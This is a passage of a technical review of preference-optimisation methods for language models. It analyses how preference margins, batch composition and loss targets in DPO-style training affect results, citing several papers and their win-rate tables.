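V / [V(1 − 1/m)] − 1 = 1/(m − 1).

This is 33% for batches of 4, 6.7% for batches of 16 and 1.6% for batches of 64. The formula assumes the dataset is much larger than a batch.

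Ru and colleagues raised the within-batch variance by 7.0–8.1% over a random shuffle on their four models. The formula gives the same gains for batches of 13 to 15 pairs, so the algorithm had probably reached the largest gain possible with a batch size of about 16.

Anticlustering is the general problem of dividing objects into equal-sized groups that are each as varied as possible. *A Fast and Effective Method for Euclidean Anticlustering* (Baumann, Goldschmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared random groups with groups formed by its own algorithm. In a dataset of 10,440 people's answers to a personality test, random groups of about 21 people contained 4.6% less variation than the optimised ones. The shortfall was 8.7% for groups of about 10 and 32.5% for groups of about 2. The 1/m rule predicts 4.8% and 9.6% for the two larger group sizes. It overestimates the shortfall for pairs, because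 even the best pairing cannot give every pair the same mean.

### Why balanced batches can steady the gradient

Dealing in strides is a form of stratified sampling. Pollsters do the same when they interview a set number of people in each region instead of leaving the regional mix to chance. Here the strata, which correspond to the pollsters' regions, are m runs of neighbouring pairs in the sorted list, and each batch takes one pair from each run.

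Zhao and Zhang (2014), in *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling*, explain how this can speed up training. Let g be the gradient over the whole dataset, η the step size, L a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and S the variance of the batch's gradient around g. The expected fall in the loss from one step is at least

η(1 − ηL/2)‖g‖² − (η²L/2) S.

Noise in the batch gradient therefore reduces the progress that a step guarantees. With uniform sampling, S is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the batch size. If the batch instead takes one example from each of several equal strata, only the variance within strata contributes to S. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) gives the extreme case of a dataset with duplicates. A stratum that contains only copies of one example adds no noise, because every draw gives the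 same gradient. The average gradient stays unbiased however one divides the data.

By this measure, RMO changes more than the 7–8% suggests. The variance of the batch means is about V/m after a shuffle, and RMO removes almost all of it. But the bound depends on gradients, not on the margins that RMO balances. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight regardless of its log-probability margin, so balancing margins helps only if pairs with similar margins also have similar gradients. If margins account for 5% of the variation in gradients, stratifying by margin can remove at most 5% of the noise. Zhao and Zhang would ideally group examples by gradient, but that requires computing every gradient before every step, so they group examples that have the same label and similar inputs.

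Ru and colleagues also want each batch to contain a broad range of margins, but their objective doesn't guarantee this. *WHOMP* (2024), a paper on assigning people to groups in randomised trials, points out that groups with equal means can have very different spreads, because extreme values tend to end up together and balance each other. In the example with twelve margins, the swap raised the average variance of the three batches but made the variances more uneven, changing them from 13.7, 13.7 and 31.5 to 44.7, 13.7 and 7.5.

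Baumann and colleagues' algorithm reduces this problem. It sorts objects by their distance from the overall mean and gives each group one object from every band of distances, so each group gets both ordinary and extreme cases. It handles millions of objects within minutes, which is fast enough for preference data.

### What the batch margins measure

The margins that RMO balances are raw differences in log-probability over whole responses, so they depend heavily on length, as in the red-wine example. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by 1 to 1.5, a margin of 148 (the standard deviation for the smaller Llama model) corresponds to a length difference of about 100 to 150 tokens. Sorting pairs by this margin may therefore mostly sort them by how much longer one response is than the other.

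If margins mainly reflected differences in length, one batch sorted by margin could consist entirely of pairs whose chosen response is much longer, and the next of pairs whose chosen response is much shorter. Training would then push the model towards long answers and short answers in turn. Mixed batches would cancel much of this effect, but the benefit would come from balancing length and have little to do with the strength of preferences.

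Consistent with this explanation, high-variance batches helped less with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over length, than with DPO. On the same dataset, they raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.2 3B over random batches by 3.8 points with DPO and 1.4 points with SimPO. A direct test would be to build batches from length differences alone and see whether they raise the win rate as much.

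### The comparison of batches

To test the batches, Ru and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from Anthropic HH and used four fifths for preference training. They split the same pairs into batches in three ways. One of these, the low-variance version, runs the swapping algorithm in reverse to make the margins in each batch as similar as possible. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with the original model's answers, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

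| Model | Within-batch variance: low, random, high | Length-controlled win rate: low, random, high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 516; 20,158; 21,793 | 49.67%, 54.00%, 56.39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 623; 19,164; 20,509 | 49.70%, 50.00%, 53.81% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 523; 19,108; 20,492 | 56.67%, 57.09%, 59.20% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 434; 17,999; 19,302 | 54.74%, 55.80%, 59.72% |

The order is the same for all four models, which is evidence that batch composition affects the win rate. The sizes of the gains are harder to explain. Going from low-variance to random batches multiplied the within-batch variance by at least 30 and raised the win rate by an average of 1.5 points. Going from random to high-variance batches added only 7–8% to the variance, yet raised the win rate by 3.1 points.

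Differences between batch means don't explain the improvement either. The variance of the batch means falls from about 97% of the total with low-variance batches to about 7% with random batches, and high-variance batches remove only the remaining 7%. If unequal means were what harmed training, most of the improvement should have come between low-variance and random batches. It did for Llama 3.2 1B, but for the other three models nearly all of it came between random and high-variance batches.

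Chance could account for part of this pattern. The paper gives standard errors of about 1.8 points for the raw win rates, but these reflect the number of test prompts and leave out the variation between training runs. A random shuffle is one of many possible orderings, and training on five or ten of them would show how often one does as well as the high-variance batches. The paper's loss curves don't resolve this either, because they compare high-variance batches only with low-variance ones, not with random shuffles.

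### The extra loss term

RMO adds a penalty to the DPO loss of each pair:

L_extra = λ σ((δ̃ − δ)/α),

where δ is the pair's margin, δ̃ is the median margin under the proxy model, and λ sets the strength. Ru and colleagues set α to 125 for DPO and 5 for SimPO, which again reflects the difference in scale between whole-response and per-token margins.

They describe the term as penalising margins below the median. In fact it pushes every margin up, with a force of

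(λ/α) σ(u) σ(−u), where u = (δ̃ − δ)/α.

This force is greatest for a pair exactly at the median and fades equally on both sides. At λ = 2 and α = 125, it peaks at 0.004. If β is 0.1, DPO starts with a force of 0.05 on each pair's log-probability margin, so the extra term adds little at first. DPO's force shrinks as the implicit margin grows, and falls below 0.004 once that margin passes about 3.2. From then on, the extra term can provide most of the force on a pair near the median, so its main effect is to keep widening margins that DPO alone would barely change.

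On Llama 3.2 1B, raising λ from 0 to 3 shifted the whole distribution of margins to the right, and the model ranked more pairs correctly. But the win rate peaked at λ = 2 and then fell, so past that point larger margins and better pair rankings no longer came with better answers.

### How much each part contributes

These are the average length-controlled win rates over the same four models, calculated from the paper's results:

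| Training | Random batches | High-variance batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| DPO with filter | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| DPO with extra loss term | 55.9% | 58.4% |
| DPO with both | 57.9% | 59.8% |

The gains from the parts overlap. The filter adds 2.8 points with random batches and 0.9 points with high-variance ones. Rearranging the batches adds 3.1 points to plain DPO and 1.9 points when the other two parts are present. On Llama 3.2 1B, the win rate rose as the filter removed up to 10% of the pairs, then declined as it removed more.

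The full method beats ordinary DPO by 5.6 points of length-controlled win rate and 4.9 points of raw win rate. The paper instead reports these gains as 3.4 and 5.2 points, respectively. In its results, those figures match the gains averaged over both measures, with 3.4 points for the version with random batches and 5.2 for the full method.

With SimPO on Llama 3.2 3B, the full method raised the length-controlled win rate from 60.0% to 63.8% on Anthropic HH and from 65.9% to 69.5% on UltraFeedback. High-variance batches alone contributed 1.4 and 1.2 points. All the models in these experiments have 3 billion parameters or fewer.

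### Reward variance and slow learning

Ru and colleagues justify the extra loss term with a theorem from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, in which Razin and colleagues study reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the gradient for one prompt is

∇E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)],

where r̄ is the average reward of the policy's responses. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the bracket is always close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. This happens even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

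A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small. The time that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the responses come from the initial policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 thus multiplies the minimum time by 10. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

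Two further theorems concern a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, for example because the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. It also shows that training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, which might happen when the model scores one good response far above everything else. The other shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a model may give well-separated scores to one policy's likely responses but not to another's.

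#### The experiments

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong reward model called ArmoRM standing in for human judgement. They also trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's labels. These differed in how much of their training data consisted of responses sampled from the policy, with the rest coming from UltraFeedback. A further reward model kept ArmoRM's rankings but squeezed its scores together. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring their variance. The table shows some of the models:

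| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised ArmoRM's score more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a weaker reward model raised the score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in ArmoRM's score. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the increase in ArmoRM's score, 0.94. These correlations come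 from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to produce slow improvement.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. Policies trained on the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner, as measured by ArmoRM, and some could get worse as they learned to exploit errors in the reward. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, which reward model worked best depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in ArmoRM score.

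### Whether the theorem supports wider margins in DPO

RMO's argument is based on the case of two equally likely responses, where the reward variance is a quarter of the squared margin. Ru and colleagues add that in DPO the policy acts as its own reward model, and conclude that training should widen the policy's margins.

The arithmetic is right, but the two responses are almost never equally likely. If the policy chooses the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the variance is

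p(1 − p) × margin².

RMO's batch margin is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At a margin of 14, the filter's threshold, p(1 − p) is less than one in a million. The formula with one quarter therefore applies only to pairs with log-probability margins near zero, which the filter is meant to remove.

A wider margin strengthens the update in reinforcement learning but weakens it in DPO. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of Δ, the reinforcement learning gradient with respect to the difference between their log-probabilities is Δ/4. The corresponding gradient in DPO has size βσ(−m), which shrinks as the implicit margin m grows. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a gap supplied by a separate model, whereas DPO's implicit margin reflects what the policy has already learned.

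Razin and colleagues don't extend their theorem to DPO, and they leave losses that contrast two responses to future work. They suggest that a larger margin during reward-model training might help, which is the closest their paper comes to supporting RMO. They warn against multiplying the rewards to raise their variance, because this also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. Rescaling didn't change the results in their preliminary tests. The theorem doesn't support varied batches, because reward variance is measured across the responses to one prompt, not across the prompts in a batch.

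#### A version of the theorem for DPO

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, try to extend the theorem to DPO. For each prompt, they sample pairs of responses from the policy, convert each reward difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, and take the variance of these probabilities. This preference variance is zero if every probability is 0.5 and reaches 0.25 if every probability is 0 or 1. They prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance computed from the policy's implicit rewards.

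As stated, this bound fails at the start of training, when every implicit margin is zero. The preference variance is then also zero, so the bound implies a zero gradient, but the gradient is zero only if the chosen and rejected responses have the same average gradient. A second bound uses an external reward model and adds an error term for its disagreement with the implicit rewards. If the external rewards reach 1 in absolute value, that term is at least 2 at the start of training, which is eight times the largest possible preference variance, so the bound is little help in predicting which prompts will produce large updates.

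The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, paired the best with the worst according to a Skywork reward model, and trained on different halves of the prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model and prompts | Highest preference variance | Random half | Lowest preference variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
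| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Prompts with high preference variance also tend to have wide gaps between their best and worst responses, so this could be another case of large explicit margins giving clearer labels. To check, Guo and colleagues also selected the half of the prompts with the widest gaps. Selecting by preference variance did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The sigmoid may explain the difference, because it makes a gap of 10 count hardly more than a gap of 4. Several clearly separated responses can therefore give a prompt a high score, but one terrible response can't do so by itself.

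## Fitting the loss to the margins

Choosing pairs and arranging batches leaves the loss itself unchanged, and the loss decides how hard training pulls on each part of the distribution. Most losses of this kind fit one formula. If d is a pair's margin before scaling (relative to the reference model in DPO, per token in SimPO), then

L = −w log σ(βd − γ).

A developer can adjust β, the target margin γ and a weight w for each pair. DPO uses γ = 0 and w = 1. The pull on d, which extends the gradient weight from DPO, is

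wβ σ(γ − βd).

A weight multiplies a pair's existing gradient. A target margin affects some pairs much more than others, because σ cannot exceed 1. At a scaled margin of 4, a target of 4 raises σ from 0.018 to 0.5, a factor of 28. At a scaled margin of −2, σ is already 0.88, so even a very large target raises it by less than 14%. Target margins therefore mostly affect pairs that the model already orders correctly, and a weight is the better tool for misordered ones.

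### What β does across the distribution

The table gives the pull in a SimPO-style loss with no target margin. The red-wine pair, with a per-token gap of 0.5, belongs in the fourth row.

| Per-token gap d | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

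At β = 2, a pair misordered by 0.5 gets 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient as a pair correctly ordered by 0.5. At β = 10, it gets 148 times as much. These ratios matter more than the absolute weights because Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient.

*ξ-DPO* describes this as a hidden filter, because a high β drops well-separated pairs from training without anyone deciding that it should. A small increase in β strengthens the pull on pairs with βd below about 1.28 and weakens it on pairs above that point. The threshold corresponds to a per-token gap of 0.64 at β = 2 and only 0.13 at β = 10.

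*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the best β depends on the data. In the results that *ξ-DPO* reproduces, the win rate for pairs with a small quality gap was highest at β = 0.1, at 43.0%, compared with 37.0% at β = 0.3 and 33.0% at β = 0.5. For pairs with a large gap, it was highest at β = 0.5, at 31.0%, compared with 28.0% at β = 0.3 and 7.0% at β = 0.1.

The win rates fit two explanations. One is that β acts as a filter. With low-gap data, a small β lets most pairs contribute about equally, and with high-gap data, a large β makes the pairs that the policy has already separated contribute little. The other is that β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. Reaching an implicit margin of 2 takes a shift of 20 in the log-probability margin at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5. High-gap pairs make large shifts easy, and Deng, Zhong and colleagues saw garbled text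 when they combined large-margin pairs with a β of 0.01.

β-DPO sets β anew for each batch:

β_batch = β[1 + k(d̄ − d₀)],

where d̄ is the batch's mean margin, d₀ is a threshold and k is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, k = 0.5 and d₀ = 1, a batch with a mean of 3 gets β = 0.2. A batch with a mean of −2 gets β = −0.05, and a negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected responses. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out this flaw, and also objects that one β must serve every pair in a mixed batch. β-DPO also filters each batch, sampling pairs with margins near d₀ more often than those at either extreme. When Sun and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on four models, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

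### A matching test of the target margin

*ξ-DPO* reports a similar experiment on SimPO's target margin, with Pythia 2.8B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge. The last column is γ/β, the per-token gap at which the chosen response counts as ahead in the loss.

| Data | β | γ | Win rate | γ/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low gap | 2 | 6 | 3.2% | 3.0 |
| Low gap | 2 | 3 | 46.9% | 1.5 |
| Low gap | 2 | 1 | 49.5% | 0.5 |
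| High gap | 10 | 6 | 31.5% | 0.6 |
| High gap | 10 | 3 | 30.7% | 0.3 |
| High gap | 10 | 1 | 30.2% | 0.1 |

The paper concludes that low-gap data is far more sensitive to γ, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the low-gap runs tested much larger values of γ/β. Only those runs went as high as 3, which requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as likely as the rejected one's, on a geometric average. The high-gap runs never went above 0.6, where the low-gap runs also did well. Because β and the data changed together, the test can't show which kind of data needs the larger target, but it does show that γ means little without β. The settings that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO correspond to γ/β between 0.2 and 0.75.

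### The ratio loss

To remove β altogether, *ξ-DPO* trains on the ratio margin, ρ = (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l|. Multiplying both average log-probabilities by β leaves ρ unchanged. The loss is

L = [LeakyReLU(ξ − ρ)]².

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. A pair below the target ξ gets a pull proportional to its shortfall, and a pair above it gets almost none. With ξ = 0.35, the shortfall is 0.55 for a misordered pair at −0.2, 0.33 for a near-zero pair at 0.02, and −0.05 for an easy pair at 0.4. The gradient is computed with the denominator |a_w + a_l| held constant, so each pull is also divided by it.

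The target is a quantile of the ratio margins that the policy gives on the data before training. The paper uses the 95% quantile for datasets ranked by a strong reward model and the 99.9% quantile for the others.

| Model | SimPO | AlphaDPO | Ratio loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
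| Gemma 2 9B | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

These win rates are length-controlled. AlphaDPO is a SimPO variant that uses a reference model to adjust the target for each pair. On writing database queries, a task with checkable answers, the model trained with the ratio loss answered 69.0% of test questions correctly, and the model trained with SimPO answered 68.7% correctly.

The ablation supports the one-sided shape of the loss. On Llama 3 with the stronger reward model, removing LeakyReLU cut the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. Plain ReLU, which applies no loss to pairs above the target, reached 57.2%. Without either function, the squared error also penalises margins above the target and pushes them back down. IPO, an earlier variant of DPO, has the same two-sided error and did very badly in Rho's summarisation tests.

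The quantile rule is weaker, because a developer cannot tell from the starting distribution of margins which quantile to use. With the 99.9% quantile instead of 95%, the same Llama model fell to 19.2% and began to repeat itself. Yet the 99.9% quantile worked on the other Llama dataset, whose starting margins have nearly the same distribution. There it gave ξ = 0.90, which requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be 19 times as negative as the chosen one's, compared with 2.1 times at ξ = 0.35. In practice, the rule narrows the search to two candidates, and the developer has to train with both to choose between them.

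### From one target to a target for each pair

The developers of Llama 2 (2023) asked annotators whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. When they trained the reward model, they subtracted a margin that depended on the answer:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − margin(strength)).

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to DPO. In their method, ODPO, the target grows with the difference between the two responses' scores:

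L = −log σ(m − α log(score_w − score_l)),

where m is the implicit margin. With α = 1, score gaps of 4, 1 and 0.5 give targets of 1.39, 0 and −0.69. A gap below 1 therefore relaxes the loss instead of tightening it, so the unit of the scores matters. In their film-review experiment, two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5 and two with opposite sentiments by at least 1. Much of the method's effect there may have come from discounting the same-sentiment pairs.

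ODPO helped most when data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, it cut the toxicity of a model's text almost by half, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. On summaries, with human scores from 1 to 7, ODPO beat DPO in 48–62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each win rate is based on 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) also uses graded feedback to treat pairs differently.

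Where no scores exist, annotators can compare preferences with each other. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, show an annotator two preference pairs and ask which preference is stronger. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the target for the stronger one:

L = −log σ(m_strong − clip(m_weak)).

Clipping keeps the target between 0 and a chosen maximum. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the target, and no gradient flows through it. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

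Each comparison trains the model only on the stronger pair. If the annotator compares randomly matched pairs, a pair at the 90th percentile of strength is used for training nine times as often as one at the 10th, so the method also selects for wide gaps. In tests on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, random matching produced the best text. Matching pairs so that each was the stronger one equally often produced the best classification accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. When a language model supplied the comparisons, Chittepu and colleagues tested only random matching, and it improved only the generated text.

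#### Targets and weights from current margins

Sun and colleagues need no extra labels. Their method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target γᵢ, chosen to minimise

average of −log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ) + τ KL(p ‖ uniform), with pᵢ = γᵢ / Σγ.

The average target stays at a base value γ₀. Raising the target increases the loss least on pairs with large margins, so the method raises it for well-separated pairs and lowers it for close and misordered ones. The KL term limits how uneven the targets can become.

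Solving the problem shows that, under that limit, the largest target in a batch can exceed the smallest by at most a factor of e^(γ₀/τ). For Mistral 7B, the published settings are γ₀ = 0.15 and τ = 10, which allow a difference of only 1.5%. If 0.15 is a multiple of β, as in SimPO's released code, the limit is still only 4%. Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose from 29.3% to 31.2%, which is hard to attribute to such small differences between targets. Qwen 2.5, whose settings allow the most variation, gained the most, rising from 33.3% to 39.0%.

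MADPO, the method in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses a weight and takes it from a separate reward model's margin h:

w = σ(c·h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

Here τ is a threshold on the reward model's scale. The factor c falls from c_max (above 1) when |h| is small to c_min (below 1) when |h| is large, and equals 1 at the threshold. If people's labels follow the reward model, the policy learns a margin of c·h for close pairs instead of h. For instance, with c = 2.85, a 62% preference becomes an 81% one.

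This sharpening comes from the weights. With c = 2.85, the weight is 1.29 at h = 0.5 and 0.51 at h = −0.5. MADPO gives less weight to labels that mildly contradict the reward model, much as a noise-corrected loss does. Strongly negative pairs get a weight of 1, because the ratio would otherwise grow exponentially and destabilise training.

Rho trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 97,712 TL;DR pairs and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting summaries, presenting them in both orders. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31–35 percentage points against DPO and by 2–11 points against β-DPO. Most of the gain came from strengthening the signal on pairs with small margins. The evidence covers only one model and one task, and the reward model scored the same pairs it had been trained on.

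Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, start from SimPO and reverse γ-PO's priorities. They argue that a large target wastes effort on pairs that the model already orders correctly, while a small one neglects its mistakes. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in a batch, their target is

βe^u if u > 0 and 0 otherwise, with u = μ(μ − m)/s.

Pairs above the batch mean get no target. Because e^u is at least 1, the target jumps to β or more as soon as a pair drops below the mean, even if the model orders it correctly. When μ is negative, the formula instead gives large targets to the best-separated pairs and none to the worst. This could happen in early batches, since the median log-probability margin before training is often about zero.

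### Three pairs through each formula

In this invented batch of three pairs, the policy's margins are 4 (easy), 0.5 (near zero) and −2 (misordered). MADPO's reward model gives the same margins. A judge gives rating gaps of 4, 0.5 and 2, and an annotator calls the near-zero preference weaker than the other two. The table shows wσ(γ − m), the pull towards the label.

| Loss | Easy | Near zero | Misordered |
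| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No target | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Fixed target of 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| ODPO | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Preference over preference | 0.03 | 0 | 0.92 |
| γ-PO (γ₀ = 1, τ = 1) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| MADPO (c from 0.5 to 4, τ = 3, λ = 1) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| AMaPO (β = 3) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In MADPO, λ sets how sharply c changes around the threshold. In the γ-PO row, the misordered pair still gets by far the most pull, even though the limit is much looser than in the published settings. γ-PO favours well-separated pairs only relative to a fixed target. AMaPO changes the pull on the near-zero pair most, because the pull on the misordered pair was already close to the maximum. Of these methods, only MADPO greatly reduces the pull on the misordered pair.

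### Which assumption about noise is right

γ-PO and AMaPO interpret a low margin differently. Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign of an unreliable label, while Deng, Feng and Lei treat it as a preference that the model has yet to learn. Suppose that a share q of the labels in some part of the distribution are wrong. Extra pull there helps on a share 1 − q of the pairs and hurts on the rest, for a net benefit proportional to 1 − 2q. AMaPO's extra force on misordered pairs is therefore justified if fewer than half of their labels are wrong, and γ-PO's caution is justified if more than half are.

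Some misordered pairs are mislabeled, and others are labeled correctly but not yet learned. When an ensemble of reward models computed the margins in HH, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels in the lowest-margin group. Before preference training, a policy gives about half of all pairs a negative per-token margin, though far fewer than half of all labels are wrong. AMaPO's assumption is therefore safest early in training. Pairs that stay misordered after the model has learned from many similar ones are more likely to be mislabeled.

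The experiments don't settle whether γ-PO works by resisting label noise. If it does, its advantage over SimPO should grow as more labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues flipped labels at random and averaged three win rates for Mistral. γ-PO led SimPO by 2.1 points with no labels flipped, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped.

AMaPO beat SimPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points of length-controlled win rate on four models, but its ablation results were mixed. For Llama 3 8B Base, trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, removing the rule that gives pairs with above-average margins a target of zero lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%. For the Instruct model, trained on labels from the small reward model PairRM, removing the rule raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Two of the other three simplified versions also beat the full method on that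 model. Noisier labels might explain why pushing harder on easy pairs raised the win rate there, but the two setups also differed in their starting model and responses.

### From the distribution to the settings

1. Collect independent labels for a sample of negative, near-zero and large-margin pairs. If more than half of the original labels in one part are wrong, drop, flip or correct that part before tuning the loss.
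2. Choose β. For DPO, start at 0.1 if explicit margins are mostly small, and also try 0.3 and 0.5 if they are wide. For SimPO, calculate σ(γ − βd) at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the starting per-token gaps. If pairs with doubtful labels get most of the pull, lower β.
3. Choose the target margin as a ratio, γ/β, starting between 0.2 and 0.75. If nearly every pair starts far below the target, lower it, because excessive targets led to collapse in both the SimPO and the ratio-loss experiments. With the ratio loss, try both the 95% and the 99.9% quantiles.
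4. Vary the target or weight by pair only if there is a trustworthy signal to set it. Ratings suit ODPO, provided that a gap of 1 is a sensible point for the target to change sign. Comparisons of strength suit the preference-over-preference loss, and a reward model trained on other data suits MADPO. If labels on misordered pairs have passed the check in step 1, a larger weight on those pairs is more direct than AMaPO's larger target.
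5. Compare the result with a fixed target that has had the same number of tuning runs, using several random seeds for each. Most of the gains from per-pair methods are only a few points, and a better-tuned β or γ could produce gains of that size.

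## Checking margins during and after training

Changing the pairs, the batches or the loss changes how margins develop, but default training logs are too coarse to track these changes. TRL, a widely used library for preference training, logs four averages during DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists them as the chosen reward, the rejected reward, the margin between them, and how often the chosen reward is higher. None of these measures the spread of the margins.

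### What to log

It helps to fix two samples of 500 to 1,000 pairs, one from the training data and one held out, and score both about ten times per epoch. For each pair, record:

- the implicit margin, summarised by its mean and its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles
- the change in each response's log-probability since the start of training, with the chosen and rejected responses kept separate
- whether the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, and whether the reference model did
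- the running total of σ(−m), the pair's weight in the gradient.

The running total shows which pairs have had the most weight in training, and it can be computed from the margins alone. Sasaki and Sato (2026) tracked it for 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. After one epoch, the top 10% of pairs held about 11–12% of the total weight. After three epochs, they held 52% for Llama 3 8B and 44% for Mistral 7B. Pairs with high totals are those whose margins stayed low, so they are worth checking for wrong labels.

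| Pattern in the logs | Likely meaning | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean margin rises, median does not | A few pairs account for the rise | Content and length of the pairs above the 95% quantile |
| Margin rises, both log-probabilities fall | Probability is moving to other responses | Fresh samples from the policy |
| Training margins rise, held-out margins stall | The model is memorising pairs | Earlier checkpoints |
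| Loss falls, share of misordered pairs hardly changes | Training is widening margins that were already positive | The reference model's margins |
| Margins and pair accuracy rise, win rate falls | Over-optimisation | Earlier checkpoints, or a larger β |

Suppose 100 pairs each have a margin of 0.5, and five of those margins then rise to 20.5. The mean margin triples to 1.5, but the median stays at 0.5 and the average loss falls only from 0.474 to 0.450. Updates for other pairs probably raised the five margins through shared parameters, because at a margin of 20 a pair's own gradient has a weight of only about two billionths. Long responses are especially prone to this, since a small change per token adds up over hundreds of tokens.

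### When both responses become less likely

Suppose that during training the chosen response's log-probability falls from −250 to −310 and the rejected one's falls from −260 to −440. The log-probability margin grows from 10 to 130, which at β = 0.1 adds 12 to the implicit reward margin. Someone who logged only margins would see a large improvement and miss that the chosen response had become e^60 times less likely.

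This is likelihood displacement, and it is not always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why some decline is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the reference model's own samples. Averaged over such samples,

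E[log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average chosen reward must fall below zero as soon as the policy moves. In one set of experiments, the win rate rose at first as the chosen reward fell, and declined only after the reward had fallen further. The training curves in *ξ-DPO* also suggest that a falling chosen reward need not mean a lower win rate. The chosen reward rises under the ratio loss and falls under AlphaDPO, yet the two methods' length-controlled win rates differ by at most 2 points.

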